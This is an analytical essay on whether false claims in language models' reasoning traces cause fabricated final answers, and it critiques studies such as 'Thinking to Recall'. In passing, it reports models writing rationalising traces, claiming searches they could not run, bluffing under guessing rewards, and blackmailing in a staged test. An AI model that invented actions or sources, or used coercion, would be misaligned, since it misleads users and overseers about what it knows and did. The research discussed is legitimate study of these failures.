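# Causal tests for whether reasoning-trace habits produce fabricated final answers

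## The question and its rival explanations

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, and many products hide it or show users only a summary. Traces contain calculations, plans and abandoned attempts, as well as statements of fact, some of which are false. For example, a model may write that it remembers a passage from a book that does not exist, or that it has just looked something up when it had no search tool. Final answers contain similar fabrications. A fabrication is a specific claim that the model presents as fact, or as something it did, without any basis.

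It is still an open question whether fabrications in the reasoning trace cause fabrications in the final answer, and the answer to it affects what developers should fix. If they do, training a model to write truthful traces should also make its final answers more truthful. If both have a common cause, such as a gap in what the model learned, the same training could make the traces truthful but leave the final answers as unreliable as before.

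### How training lets false steps through

Developers build reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The training is outcome-graded when the score depends only on the final answer. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, the first version of the model, was given a template with one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer. It wrote 16 outputs for each question. A rule compared each final answer with the reference answer and added a reward for using the tags properly, but nothing checked the reasoning itself.

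The algorithm then converts each output's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all 16 use the tags correctly, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every token (word fragment) in an output gets the same advantage, so an invented memory of a textbook in a right output is reinforced as much as the sound algebra beside it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, suspect that giving every token the same credit contributes to factual errors in reasoning models.

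Models reach correct answers through bad reasoning often enough to matter. *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, counted about 20,600 such responses among some 230,000 (8.9%) in one pass through the training questions. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected 32 maths problems that a small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of the time. The same fault appeared in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These are not general rates, because Mang and colleagues chose problems that were likely to mislead models, and the faults were mostly logical errors rather than invented facts.

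Outcome grading would train out invented memories if they usually led to wrong answers on the training questions, so the habits that survive do those answers little harm, or even some good. Anyone who blames trace habits for fabricated answers therefore has to explain why a habit that was harmless in training leads to fabricated answers afterwards. One plausible explanation is that training questions mostly have answers the model can work out, while users also ask for facts it never learned.

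### Four routes to one wrong date

Suppose someone asks a model when the lighthouse at Harrowmere, a made-up town, went into service. The right answer is 1874, but the model answers 1862, without hedging and without any basis for that year.

The answer may have included the year because the trace did, an explanation called trace-carried fabrication. Models sample text partly at random, and in this run the trace happened to include the sentence "I recall that the county history gives 1862." The answer then repeated the year. If this explanation is right, the model would have replied that it did not know in a run without that sentence.

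Missing knowledge may have produced both statements. On this explanation, the model never learned the date and writes a plausible year wherever the text needs one. It did so in the trace, and it would have done so in the answer even without the sentence about the county history, perhaps giving 1862 or 1859. A reward for guessing, which *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies as a source of bluffing, could also have caused both.

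The model may instead have invented the year while writing the final answer, which is called an answer-stage fabrication. In this case, 1862 first appears in the final answer. The trace contains no year and may even include a remark that no source comes to mind.

The remaining possibility is that the model's internal state favoured 1862 before the trace began, and the county history entered the trace as a justification. Something similar happens when models decide whether to call an external tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict that decision from a model's internal activity, in some cases before it had written a word of reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the decision the other way, between 7% and 79% of examples flipped, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained a rationalisation of the new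 choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a readable candidate answer does not by itself show that the model has settled on it, because the reading may only pick up a word the model is about to write. The flips are better evidence than the predictions, but choosing whether to use a tool is a fairly different task from recalling a date.

| What produced 1862 | Is 1862 in the trace? | Answer if the false sentence never appears | Answer with no trace at all |
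|---|---|---|---|
| The trace | Yes | "I don't know" | Usually "I don't know" |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | An invented year, often a different one | An invented year, often a different one |
| The answer stage | No | There is no sentence to remove | Probably an invented year |
| An earlier leaning | Yes | 1862 | 1862 |

An earlier paper, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes four possible causal structures linking instruction, trace and answer. In a "causal chain", the instruction shapes the trace and only the trace shapes the answer. In a "common cause" structure, the instruction shapes both, and the trace has no effect on the answer. In a third structure, the instruction shapes the trace and both shape the answer. In the fourth, neither the wording of the instruction nor the trace affects the answer. One model could fit different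 structures on different tasks. For example, putting random wrong digits in GPT-3.5's working cut its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 74% to 2%, but made no significant difference on plain addition.

Their common-cause structure doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from an answer settled in advance. Separating the two helps when studying fabrications, and one way to do so is to repeat the question. If twenty runs of the lighthouse question give many different years, the model lacks the knowledge, but if they keep giving 1862, it already leans toward that answer.

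### One answer, or a habit

"Do false traces cause fabricated answers?" can be a question about a single run or about training. In a single run, the question is whether the answer would change if a particular claim were absent from the trace. The training question is whether a trace habit, a learned tendency to write a certain kind of statement such as invented recollections, raises the share of answers that are fabrications.

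The run-level and training-level questions can have different answers. Even if removing the false claim from each trace eliminates every fabricated answer in a test, retraining the model to drop the habit could leave the fabrication rate unchanged, because the retrained model might start inventing facts at the answer stage instead. Conversely, a trace may contain four invented recollections that all point to 1862. Deleting any one of them would not change the answer, but a model without the habit could have written none of them and said it did not know.

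Counting changed answers can also mislead. If deleting part of the trace changes a fabricated date from 1862 to 1859, an experimenter who counts changed answers will blame the trace for the fabrication, even though the new answer is also fabricated. Counting fabricated answers avoids this error and is the measure that matters for reliability.

### Splitting the effect of training

Some notation makes the training-level question exact. Let Q be the question, R the trace, A the answer and T the training, with T = 0 for the original recipe and T = 1 for a recipe that differs in one respect, say by encouraging invented recollections. The model writes a trace and then an answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over possible traces, as *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets out in slightly different symbols:

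P(A | Q) = Σ_R P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Training can alter which traces the model writes, P(R | Q), or what it answers after a given trace, P(A | Q, R). To pull these apart, mix the two models. Let F(a, r) be the share of questions that end in a fabricated answer when the model with training r writes the trace and the model with training a continues from it to the answer. Then:

- total effect = F(1, 1) − F(0, 0)
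- trace-carried effect = F(0, 1) − F(0, 0)
- direct effect = F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)

In a hypothetical example, the original model fabricates answers on 20% of questions and the retrained model on 35%. The original model fabricates on 28% when it answers from the retrained model's traces, and the retrained model on 24% when it answers from the original's. The total effect is 15 percentage points, of which 8 pass through the trace and 4 do not. The other 3 appear only when the retrained model answers from its own traces, for instance because retraining also made it rely more on them.

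This way of dividing an effect is called causal mediation analysis. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied it to traces, but altered the question rather than the training. On grade-school maths, giving ChatGPT a trace written for the altered question lowered its accuracy by 56 points, while altering the question and keeping the trace fixed lowered it by 1 point. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did the same with hints added to the prompt, and again the split varied with the model, the task and the kind of hint. In one reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, a hint hidden in metadata had a negative effect through the trace, meaning that the trace pushed the model away from the hinted answer.

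Some evidence suggests that training alters more than the text of the trace. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model outcome-graded training in maths, and the number of tasks that fitted a causal chain rose from one to four out of six. Scrambling the written reasoning did about as much damage after training (59% of the possible maximum) as before (61%). The change came mainly because misleading suggestions in the prompt had much less influence on the answer.

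A trace-carried effect above zero would not show which habit caused it. Retraining may also make traces longer or vaguer, and those changes count towards F(0, 1). The effect could be attributed to invented recollections only if the two sets of traces differed in no other way.

### What each kind of test can separate

Tracking is the least intrusive test. Graders mark false claims in traces and count how often the answers repeat them. This identifies fabrications that arise at the answer stage, because the trace has no matching claim. It can't distinguish the other routes from one another, because an obscure question can cause errors in both the trace and the answer. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that grouping naturally occurring traces shows only association. A trace can even be entirely wrong without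 harming the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model solved 82% of maths problems of a familiar kind while every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. Graders also need to distinguish source support, meaning that a supplied document backs the statement, from causal faithfulness, meaning that the written trace determined the answer. Much of the literature calls both "faithfulness".

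Editing the trace comes closer to answering the run-level question. The experimenter deletes, corrects or plants a claim, then lets the model continue. This should isolate fabrication carried by the trace, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often restate a deleted idea later, and so resampled until the idea stayed out. TheOpen paper also tested sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail in a staged scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced in context reduced blackmail by as much as 100%. An edit that has no effect may therefore show only that the model ignored text it had not written.

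*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes another trap, which is that models given a finished trace tend to copy the answer stated in it rather than rework the steps. If an experimenter corrects the sentence about the county history but leaves "so it was 1862" at the end, the correction will appear to have no effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants hints in traces to see whether the answers change. A change proves that a trace can steer an answer, but it is little evidence of how often a model's own false claims do.

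Transplanting gives a model a trace from another run or another model, which is how one would measure F(0, 1) and F(1, 0). *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) suggests the method is workable, since complete traces brought the receiving models close to the performance of the model that wrote them. But a transplant can also pass on an answer that the donor had favoured from the start. Macar and colleagues showed a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picked out traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the same model increasingly long portions of these traces. The hinted answer generally became more likely as the portion grew, which shows that the trace alone could pass on the hint's influence.

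Researchers test whether an answer exists before its justification by cutting the trace off and forcing an immediate reply. If the model answers 1862 before the false sentence has appeared, that sentence did not cause the answer. Results so far depend on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that fewer than 5% of eventually correct answers were available after the first step. Mang and colleagues asked a small maths model for answers without a trace and searched its 64 most likely candidates, a generous allowance. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems on which the trace had jumped to the result without a derivation, and for 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) truncates after every sentence to find where an answer becomes fixed, but it excludes problems that the model gets right with no trace, so it cannot measure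 how often the answer was there from the beginning. Forced replies are also harder to interpret in cases of fabrication, because they leave little room for "I don't know", and a model that lacks the fact will also give a year.

A step-level penalty changes the model's training instead of editing a trace. In Li and Ng's version, a second model compares each sentence of the trace with supplied evidence. If a sentence contradicts the evidence in an output that otherwise scored well, the algorithm reverses the sign of that sentence's advantage. If fabricated answers then become rarer, that is evidence about the habit, which editing a single trace can't test. But the drop reflects the penalty's total effect, not just its effect through the trace. The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so an update that discourages false sentences in the trace may also discourage them in the answer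 directly.

### Why comparing two models settles neither question

Much of the worry about reasoning models began with simple comparisons of their error counts with those of ordinary models. Li and Ng compared six such pairs on three tests of factual reliability and found more hallucination after reasoning training. They also reviewed by hand 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

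The gap between two such models is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), where T stands for everything that differs between them. For R1, T includes more than outcome-graded training, because DeepSeek also added conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, a round of supervised training that included writing tasks, and a helpfulness score based only on the final summary. In four of Li and Ng's six pairs, the reasoning model was trained to imitate R1's outputs rather than through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues object to comparisons of this type in general because data, rewards and optimisation change together.

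A perfectly matched pair would remove that objection but still give only the total effect, which could be 15 points whether all of it passed through the trace or none did. Two averages also cannot show what would have happened in any single run. The hand-sorted errors don't resolve this, because a wrong step followed by a wrong answer is consistent with fabrication carried by the trace, with missing knowledge, and with an answer settled in advance. The 200 cases also include only questions that R1 got wrong, so they leave out false steps that were followed by a correct answer.

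## Tracking false facts from trace to answer: the "Thinking to Recall" study

Filling the gap left by Li and Ng's hand-sorted errors requires traces from a single model, some ending in right answers and some in wrong ones. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) collected such traces on a large scale in *Thinking to Recall*. Their main question was why thinking helps a model remember simple facts, and the audit of false facts was one part of that work.

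### The same model with thinking on and off

The study used three hybrid models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. A setting controls whether each model writes a trace first or answers straight away. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them can't come from one having more stored knowledge.

The questions test memory, without documents or search. SimpleQA-Verified has 1,000 short factual questions, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gekhman and colleagues also drew 250 questions for each of four templates from a larger collection called EntityQuestions. The templates ask who wrote a work, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which music label represents an artist. They chose these templates because each has many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rare. Both sets require little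 reasoning, and about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only a single fact.

The models answered each question up to 100 times in each mode. The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k.

Pass@k is a good measure of what a model can recall but a poor measure of how often it fabricates, because one right answer among 100 earns full credit even if the rest are fabricated. A model that answered the lighthouse question with 100 different years would have a fair chance of including 1874. But more varied answers are probably not why thinking helps, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a related study of factual recall, ruled this out as the main mechanism in models trained to think.

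Gekhman and colleagues ran the audit and the experiments that follow only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which offered the best balance of speed and quality.

### Turning a trace into a list of checked facts

In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracts every complete statement of fact from a trace, leaving out plans, bare names and remarks about the question. Flash deletes statements that only repeat the question. Pro then deletes any statement that gives away the answer, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model gave. Finally, Flash checks each remaining fact separately with web search and labels it correct, incorrect, unknown or too vague to judge.

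Gekhman and colleagues excluded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't judge. They called a remaining trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect.

The pipeline deletes statements that reveal the answer, which changes what the audit can detect. In the lighthouse example, it would delete "I recall that the county history gives 1862" but might keep a claim that the harbour opened in 1859 or that a certain engineer designed the tower. The audit therefore tests whether false statements about related matters accompany wrong answers, not whether a particular false claim passes from the trace into the answer. Without the deletion, the result would be nearly circular, since a trace that ends "so it was 1862" contains a false fact whenever 1862 is wrong. But the deletion also removes the most obvious cases of fabrication, in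 which the answer repeats a detail invented in the trace.

Some of the labels may be wrong because the checker is instructed to mark a fact incorrect if a search finds no evidence for it. A true but obscure statement can therefore count as a hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all 20, but with only ten checks per label, the error rate for each could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

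"Thinking to Recall" reports the share of correct answers, which also differs slightly from a measure of fabrication because answering "I don't know" lowers that share as much as inventing a name does.

### The pooled gap, and how hard questions could create it

When Gekhman and colleagues pooled the traces from all questions, clean traces ended in a correct answer much more often than traces with a false fact. The rates were 41.4% and 26.4% on SimpleQA-Verified, and 71.1% and 32.2% on EntityQuestions.

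Difficulty alone could produce gaps of this size. Take one easy question and one hard question, each with 100 traces, and suppose that false facts have no effect at all on the answers:

| | Clean traces with a correct answer | Traces with a false fact and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Hard question | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 58 of 100 (58%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

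Within each question, clean traces and traces with false facts lead to correct answers equally often. Pooling the two questions creates a 36-point gap, because most of the clean traces come from the easy question and most of the others from the hard one.

This plausibly happens with real questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates facts that a model has stored in its weights from facts it has not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not produce directly, but only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored. A model that never learned when the Harrowmere lighthouse opened probably learned little else about Harrowmere. It would then make mistakes about the harbour and the engineer as well as the date, without either error causing the other. The pooled figures fit this missing-knowledge explanation as well as they fit fabrication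 carried from the trace into the answer.

### Comparing traces of the same question

To address this problem, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question. They kept only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted each remaining question as a point, with the share of clean traces that ended correctly on the horizontal axis and the same share for traces with a false fact on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

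A straight line fitted to the points had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues take a slope below 1 as evidence that traces with false facts are less likely to end in a correct answer, even after controlling for difficulty.

Chance alone also pulls the slope below 1, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Each share is estimated from a limited number of traces. If a question's clean traces happen to do unusually well, its point lands too far to the right. Its other traces get no matching boost, so the point tends to fall below the diagonal. If the clean traces happen to do unusually badly, the point lands too far to the left and tends to fall above the diagonal. These errors spread the points horizontally and flatten the fitted line, an effect called regression dilution.

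Its size is easy to work out. Suppose that false facts have no effect, so that each question has one true rate of correct answers, p, for both kinds of trace. Suppose also that every question has n clean traces. Chance errors in the two shares are independent, so the covariance between the shares is just the variance of p. The variance of the horizontal share is larger, because it includes sampling error. The slope is the first divided by the second:

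expected slope = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / n)

If the true rates average 0.5 with a variance of 0.08, then E[p(1 − p)] is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. That variance is close to what it would be if the rates were spread evenly from 0 (never right) to 1 (always right). With ten clean traces per question, the expected slope is 0.08 / 0.097, or about 0.82, and with 50 it is about 0.96.

| Clean traces per question | Expected slope if false facts have no effect |
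|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 13 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

On these assumptions, with about 11 clean traces per question, the slope would be 0.84 even if false facts had no effect, and with about 13 it would be 0.86. If the questions were more alike in difficulty, with a variance of 0.05, the slope would be 0.86 even with 25 clean traces per question.

So how we should interpret the slopes depends on how many clean traces the questions had. Gekhman and colleagues state the minimum, ten, but not the typical number, which could be anywhere from ten to 90. Even an average wouldn't be quite enough, because questions with few clean traces contribute most of the error.

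The height of the line also matters. If noise were the only cause, traces with false facts would do no worse on average, and the line would cross the diagonal at the average question. With an average of 0.5 and a slope of 0.84, it would meet the vertical axis at 0.08. A line of the same slope through the origin would instead mean that traces with false facts were right 16% less often at every level of difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues discuss only the slope. They colour the points red above the diagonal and green below it, but do not give the number of each in the text.

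Those counts would help, although they can mislead when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose a question has a true accuracy of 5% and only ten clean traces. About 60% of the time, none of those ten will be correct, and if the question has 80 other traces, a few of them probably will be. The point would then lie above the diagonal by chance. Averaging the difference between the two shares over all questions would be sounder, because chance errors then cancel out. Another check is to swap the axes and fit the line again. If false facts lowered accuracy in proportion, with little noise, the new slope would be about 1.19. If noise alone produced the result and the groups were similar in size, the slope would again be below 1. Both checks need only the data that Gekhman and colleagues already have.

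### Why runs of the same question can still differ

Even a well-measured gap within questions would not establish its cause. On one run, the model might confuse Harrowmere with a similarly named town, and that confusion would produce both the false facts about the harbour and the wrong date. On another run, the model might favour 1862 from the start and recall details that fit the year, such as a harbour act of 1860. The pipeline would delete a statement of the answer but might well keep the harbour act.

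Trace length is another possible cause. If each fact has a 10% chance of being false, a trace with three facts has a 73% chance of containing no false ones, but a trace with 15 facts has only a 21% chance. A model may list more facts before it answers a question that is hard for it. Long traces would then contain more false facts and end in wrong answers more often, even if the false facts didn't cause the wrong answers.

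Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to this study, and add the model's confidence to the list of possible causes.

The wording of the claim has softened a little since the paper appeared in March 2026, and the softer version suits the evidence better. The paper's abstract states that hallucinating facts during reasoning "increases the likelihood of hallucinations in the final answer". In *Thinking to recall*, a June post on Google's research site, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) write that a model is less likely to reach the right answer when its trace contains a hallucinated fact, and infer that recall through related facts "might be fragile".

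### What keeping only clean traces gains

Another part of the study gives a more useful estimate of the association. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that generates many traces for a question and keeps only those that meet some standard. For each question, they used the 100 existing samples to calculate the chance that a trace meeting the standard would end in a correct answer, then averaged over questions. A few questions had no trace that met the strictest standard, which left 975 and 961 questions.

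| Traces the system may choose from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues emphasise the whole improvement from the top row to the bottom, a relative gain of 12.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 5.1% on EntityQuestions. About two-thirds of the SimpleQA-Verified gain comes from choosing traces that state any facts at all. Requiring those facts to be correct adds 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

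These gains are much smaller than the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points, but the two aren't directly comparable. The simulation counts each question once, so easy questions can't dominate the clean group as they do in the pooled figures. The pooled gap also compares clean traces with traces that contain a false fact, whereas the simulation compares clean traces with a mixture of both. Suppose that on some question 60% of clean traces and 50% of the others end correctly, and that half the traces are clean. The mixture scores 55%, so keeping only clean traces gains 5 points, although the gap between the two groups is 10.

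The gain on a question is the gap multiplied by the share of its traces that contain a false fact. If half of the fact-stating traces contained a false fact, gains of 1.1 and 1.4 points would imply typical gaps within a question of roughly 2 and 3 points. If only a fifth did, the gaps would be about 5.5 and 7 points. Gaps of 15 and 39 points would require shares of about 7% and 4%. Shares that low seem unlikely, because overall accuracy would then be close to the accuracy of clean traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy for all fact-stating traces is 30.2%, which is much nearer to the 26.4% for traces with a false fact than to the 41.4% for clean ones.

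The conversion is approximate because the share of false traces and the gap both vary from question to question, and because the middle row of the simulation may include traces whose facts the checker couldn't judge. Still, the conversion suggests that most of the pooled gap reflects differences between questions, and that the association within a question is a few points. Unlike the fitted slope, this kind of average isn't biased by chance errors in the clean group. But Gekhman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the average, and they are needed to interpret a difference of about one point.

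The gain doesn't show that correcting the facts would improve the answers, either. The simulation selects runs that were already going well, perhaps because the model had identified the right town. Gekhman and Herzig suggest that developers could use the finding in training by rewarding intermediate steps that evidence supports, but they haven't carried out that training.

### Replacing the trace with a meaningless string

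Gekhman and colleagues did intervene on traces in two other experiments. In one, they replaced the model's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and then had the model answer. This filler contains no facts, true or false, so any benefit must come from something other than the content of the trace.

Compared with thinking off, filler raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to extra computation, since a model performs another round of internal processing for every token it reads or writes. A simpler explanation could be that the model works better in thinking mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To test this, they kept thinking on but supplied "Let me think." only once. The repeated version did consistently better,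 so the length of the filler matters too.

On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input reached about 2,000 tokens. Performance then fell steadily as the input grew to about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Filler did not match a real trace at any length.

The Pennington question shows that a trace may need very little content to help the model answer correctly. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered 2019. With thinking on, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a search the model couldn't run. Filler of the same length also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." did not. Gekhman and colleagues note that plans for searches the model couldn't run were common in the traces. Outcome-graded training might preserve this habit of pretending to search partly because, even though the text itself contributes nothing,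 the computation involved in writing it can lead to a correct answer, which earns the reward.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also supports the idea that models can use filler. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from it in 2023, but the paper reports that more recent models do benefit, without special training. In one task, the model must recall a fact, such as Mozart's age at death, and add a number to it. A few hundred dots or counting numbers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 54% to about 72%. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from one question to another that had the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.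 The dots were the same for both questions, so the information must have been in the model's internal state.

The choice of filler can matter for reasons unrelated to computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds on a Qwen3 model that was already about 90% accurate at multiplying four-digit numbers. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it almost to zero, apparently because they pushed the model into a different kind of behaviour. The sentence "Let me think." may itself prompt more careful answers. The single-sentence control accounts for the sentence's meaning, but not for any effect of repeating it hundreds of times.

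The filler result limits how much the words of a trace can contribute on average. In the selection simulation, full traces give single-answer accuracy of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Compared with the filler scores, the content adds a net of about 2 points and 1.5 points, although the simulation used slightly fewer questions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to recalled facts, but they base this on pass@k over as many as 100 answers. For the single answer a user normally sees, filler alone provides most of the improvement.

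The net contribution could be small even if true facts often correct an answer and false facts often spoil one, because the two effects would offset each other. The filler runs could help separate them, because the model answers the same questions with and without its own statements. If it still answers 1862 after a page of "Let me think.", an invented county history wasn't necessary for the error. Gekhman and colleagues report how many answers were correct under filler, but not whether the wrong ones matched the wrong answers that followed real traces.

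### Transplanting the recalled facts

In the other experiment, Gekhman and colleagues reduced a trace to a list of its facts, left out any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model in two ways. With thinking on, they replaced the trace with the list. With thinking off, they added the list to the prompt as background information. Each version had a control that replaced the facts with meaningless sentences of about the same length.

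The fact lists did considerably better than the controls in both modes. They worked best in place of a trace, where they matched full thinking on EntityQuestions with far less text. But the version with thinking off is in some ways more convincing, because using background information in a prompt is a familiar task for a model. Traces that are just lists of facts are rare in its training, and it might respond to one oddly.

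Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the result with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, its trace listed all ten kings. The pipeline removed the statement that named the tenth. Given the remaining facts, the model correctly answered "Birendra" with thinking off. When it was given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

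To test whether the lists still gave the answer away in some less obvious form, Gekhman and colleagues deleted every fact that mentioned the answer in any context. The lists then helped less, but still clearly more than the control.

This is causal evidence, because the answers changed with the content of the text while the model, the question and the approximate length stayed the same. It rules out the idea that a trace on such questions merely accompanies an answer already settled. It also supports the first of the two conditions for trace-carried fabrication, that the facts in a trace can alter the answer.

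The experiment does not test the other half of the claim, that false facts make the answer worse. Gekhman and colleagues transplanted each list whole, true and false facts together, so they did not compare matched lists that differed only in whether the facts were true. The lists helped on balance, even though some presumably contained errors. The false facts may have done harm that the true ones outweighed, or they may have made little difference. A list of Nepalese kings with one wrong name might still bring the tenth to mind. A false claim that the lighthouse opened with the harbour in 1862 would probably do more damage, because it points to a particular wrong answer.

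Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, ran a similar transplant but separated the model that supplies the facts more strictly from the model that answers. They trained one model to write short factual statements, each linking two things by a relation, and gave these to a second model whose weights stayed fixed. The second model also received a few retrieved facts that were not enough to settle the question. Since only the inserted statements varied, any change in its answers had to come from them. With Qwen3-8B, the statements raised average accuracy from 26.4% to 33.2% on three sets of questions that require several facts.

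The evidence from Ying and colleagues also concerns how inserted statements help answers, rather than how they harm them. They rewarded the first model when the second answered correctly, and added a small reward for proper formatting. Neither reward depended on whether the statements were true, and neither discouraged statements that gave the answer outright. Another language model judged that more than 80% of the inserted statements supplied factual links missing from the retrieved material. That figure doesn't show how the remaining statements affected the answers, which is what matters for fabrication.

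A trace as a whole can affect answers far more than particular claims in it do, so the effect of false claims has to be tested separately. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) examined models that often misstate which functional groups, such as alcohols, a molecule contains. Replacing the whole trace changed about 30% of answers that had been correct. Corrupting only the trace's claims about functional groups changed 34 of 669 answers (5.1%), while corrupting the same kind of information in the question changed 276 (41.3%). Recalling a date may be different, because a chemistry model can look back at the molecule described in the question, whereas a question about a lighthouse contains nothing that would correct a false memory.

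## Correcting false claims inside a trace

Researchers can test whether a false claim affects the final answer by correcting it partway through the trace and letting the model continue. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about the documents that define how the internet works. The model usually accepted the correction and still gave a false answer.

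### Questions built on internet standards

These documents, called Requests for Comments (RFCs), each have a number, a publication date and a fixed text, and many replace older RFCs, so graders can check almost anything a model writes about them. Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write questions from the RFCs and answer each one five times. Filtering left 1,515 questions and 7,575 answers.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two types of hallucination. Type I, "seen but unlearned", concerns facts that were in R1's training data but that it failed to learn. The questions for this type follow templates, such as one asking for an RFC's publication date. Type II concerns claims that the training data lacked or contradicted. To produce Type II hallucinations, they put three false facts into each question. One question asks why certain network nodes must validate UDP checksums to prevent the forgery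 of HMACs. UDP checksums detect accidental damage to data, and validating them does not prevent the forgery of HMACs, which authenticate messages.

Both names rest on an assumption about the contents of R1's training data. For a causal test, the more useful difference is that the falsehood comes from the model in Type I and from the question in Type II.

| Group | Questions | Rule for keeping a question | Number kept | False claims per trace |
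|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Templates about dates and replaced documents | At least 4 of 5 answers wrong, and consistent | 439 | 6.73 |
| Correct-answer control | "Why" questions without false facts | All 5 answers right | 500 | 0.25 |
| Type II | "Why" questions with three false facts | At least 4 of 5 answers fail to correct all three | 484 | 7.01 |
| Error-rejected control | Same as Type II | All 5 answers correct all three | 92 | Not reported |

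The difference in false claims is large, but it can't show that false claims cause false answers. Type I questions ask for dates and document numbers, while the control questions ask for explanations. A model can often explain a protocol from general knowledge, but it can't work out a publication date that way. Lu and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether R1 answered them correctly, so the control contains only questions that were easy for R1.

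R1 abandoned many of its own false claims before it answered. In Type I traces, it corrected 42% of them, rejected 13%, and left 46% in place. The control traces had few false claims, and 74% of those stayed in place, but the answers were still right.

R1 also went back over its reasoning more often in the hallucinated traces, averaging 9.33 times in a Type I trace compared with 4.40 in the control. Lu and colleagues conclude that this re-examination, which they call reflection, amplifies false claims. It could also result from missing knowledge, since a model that can't recall a fact may keep trying.

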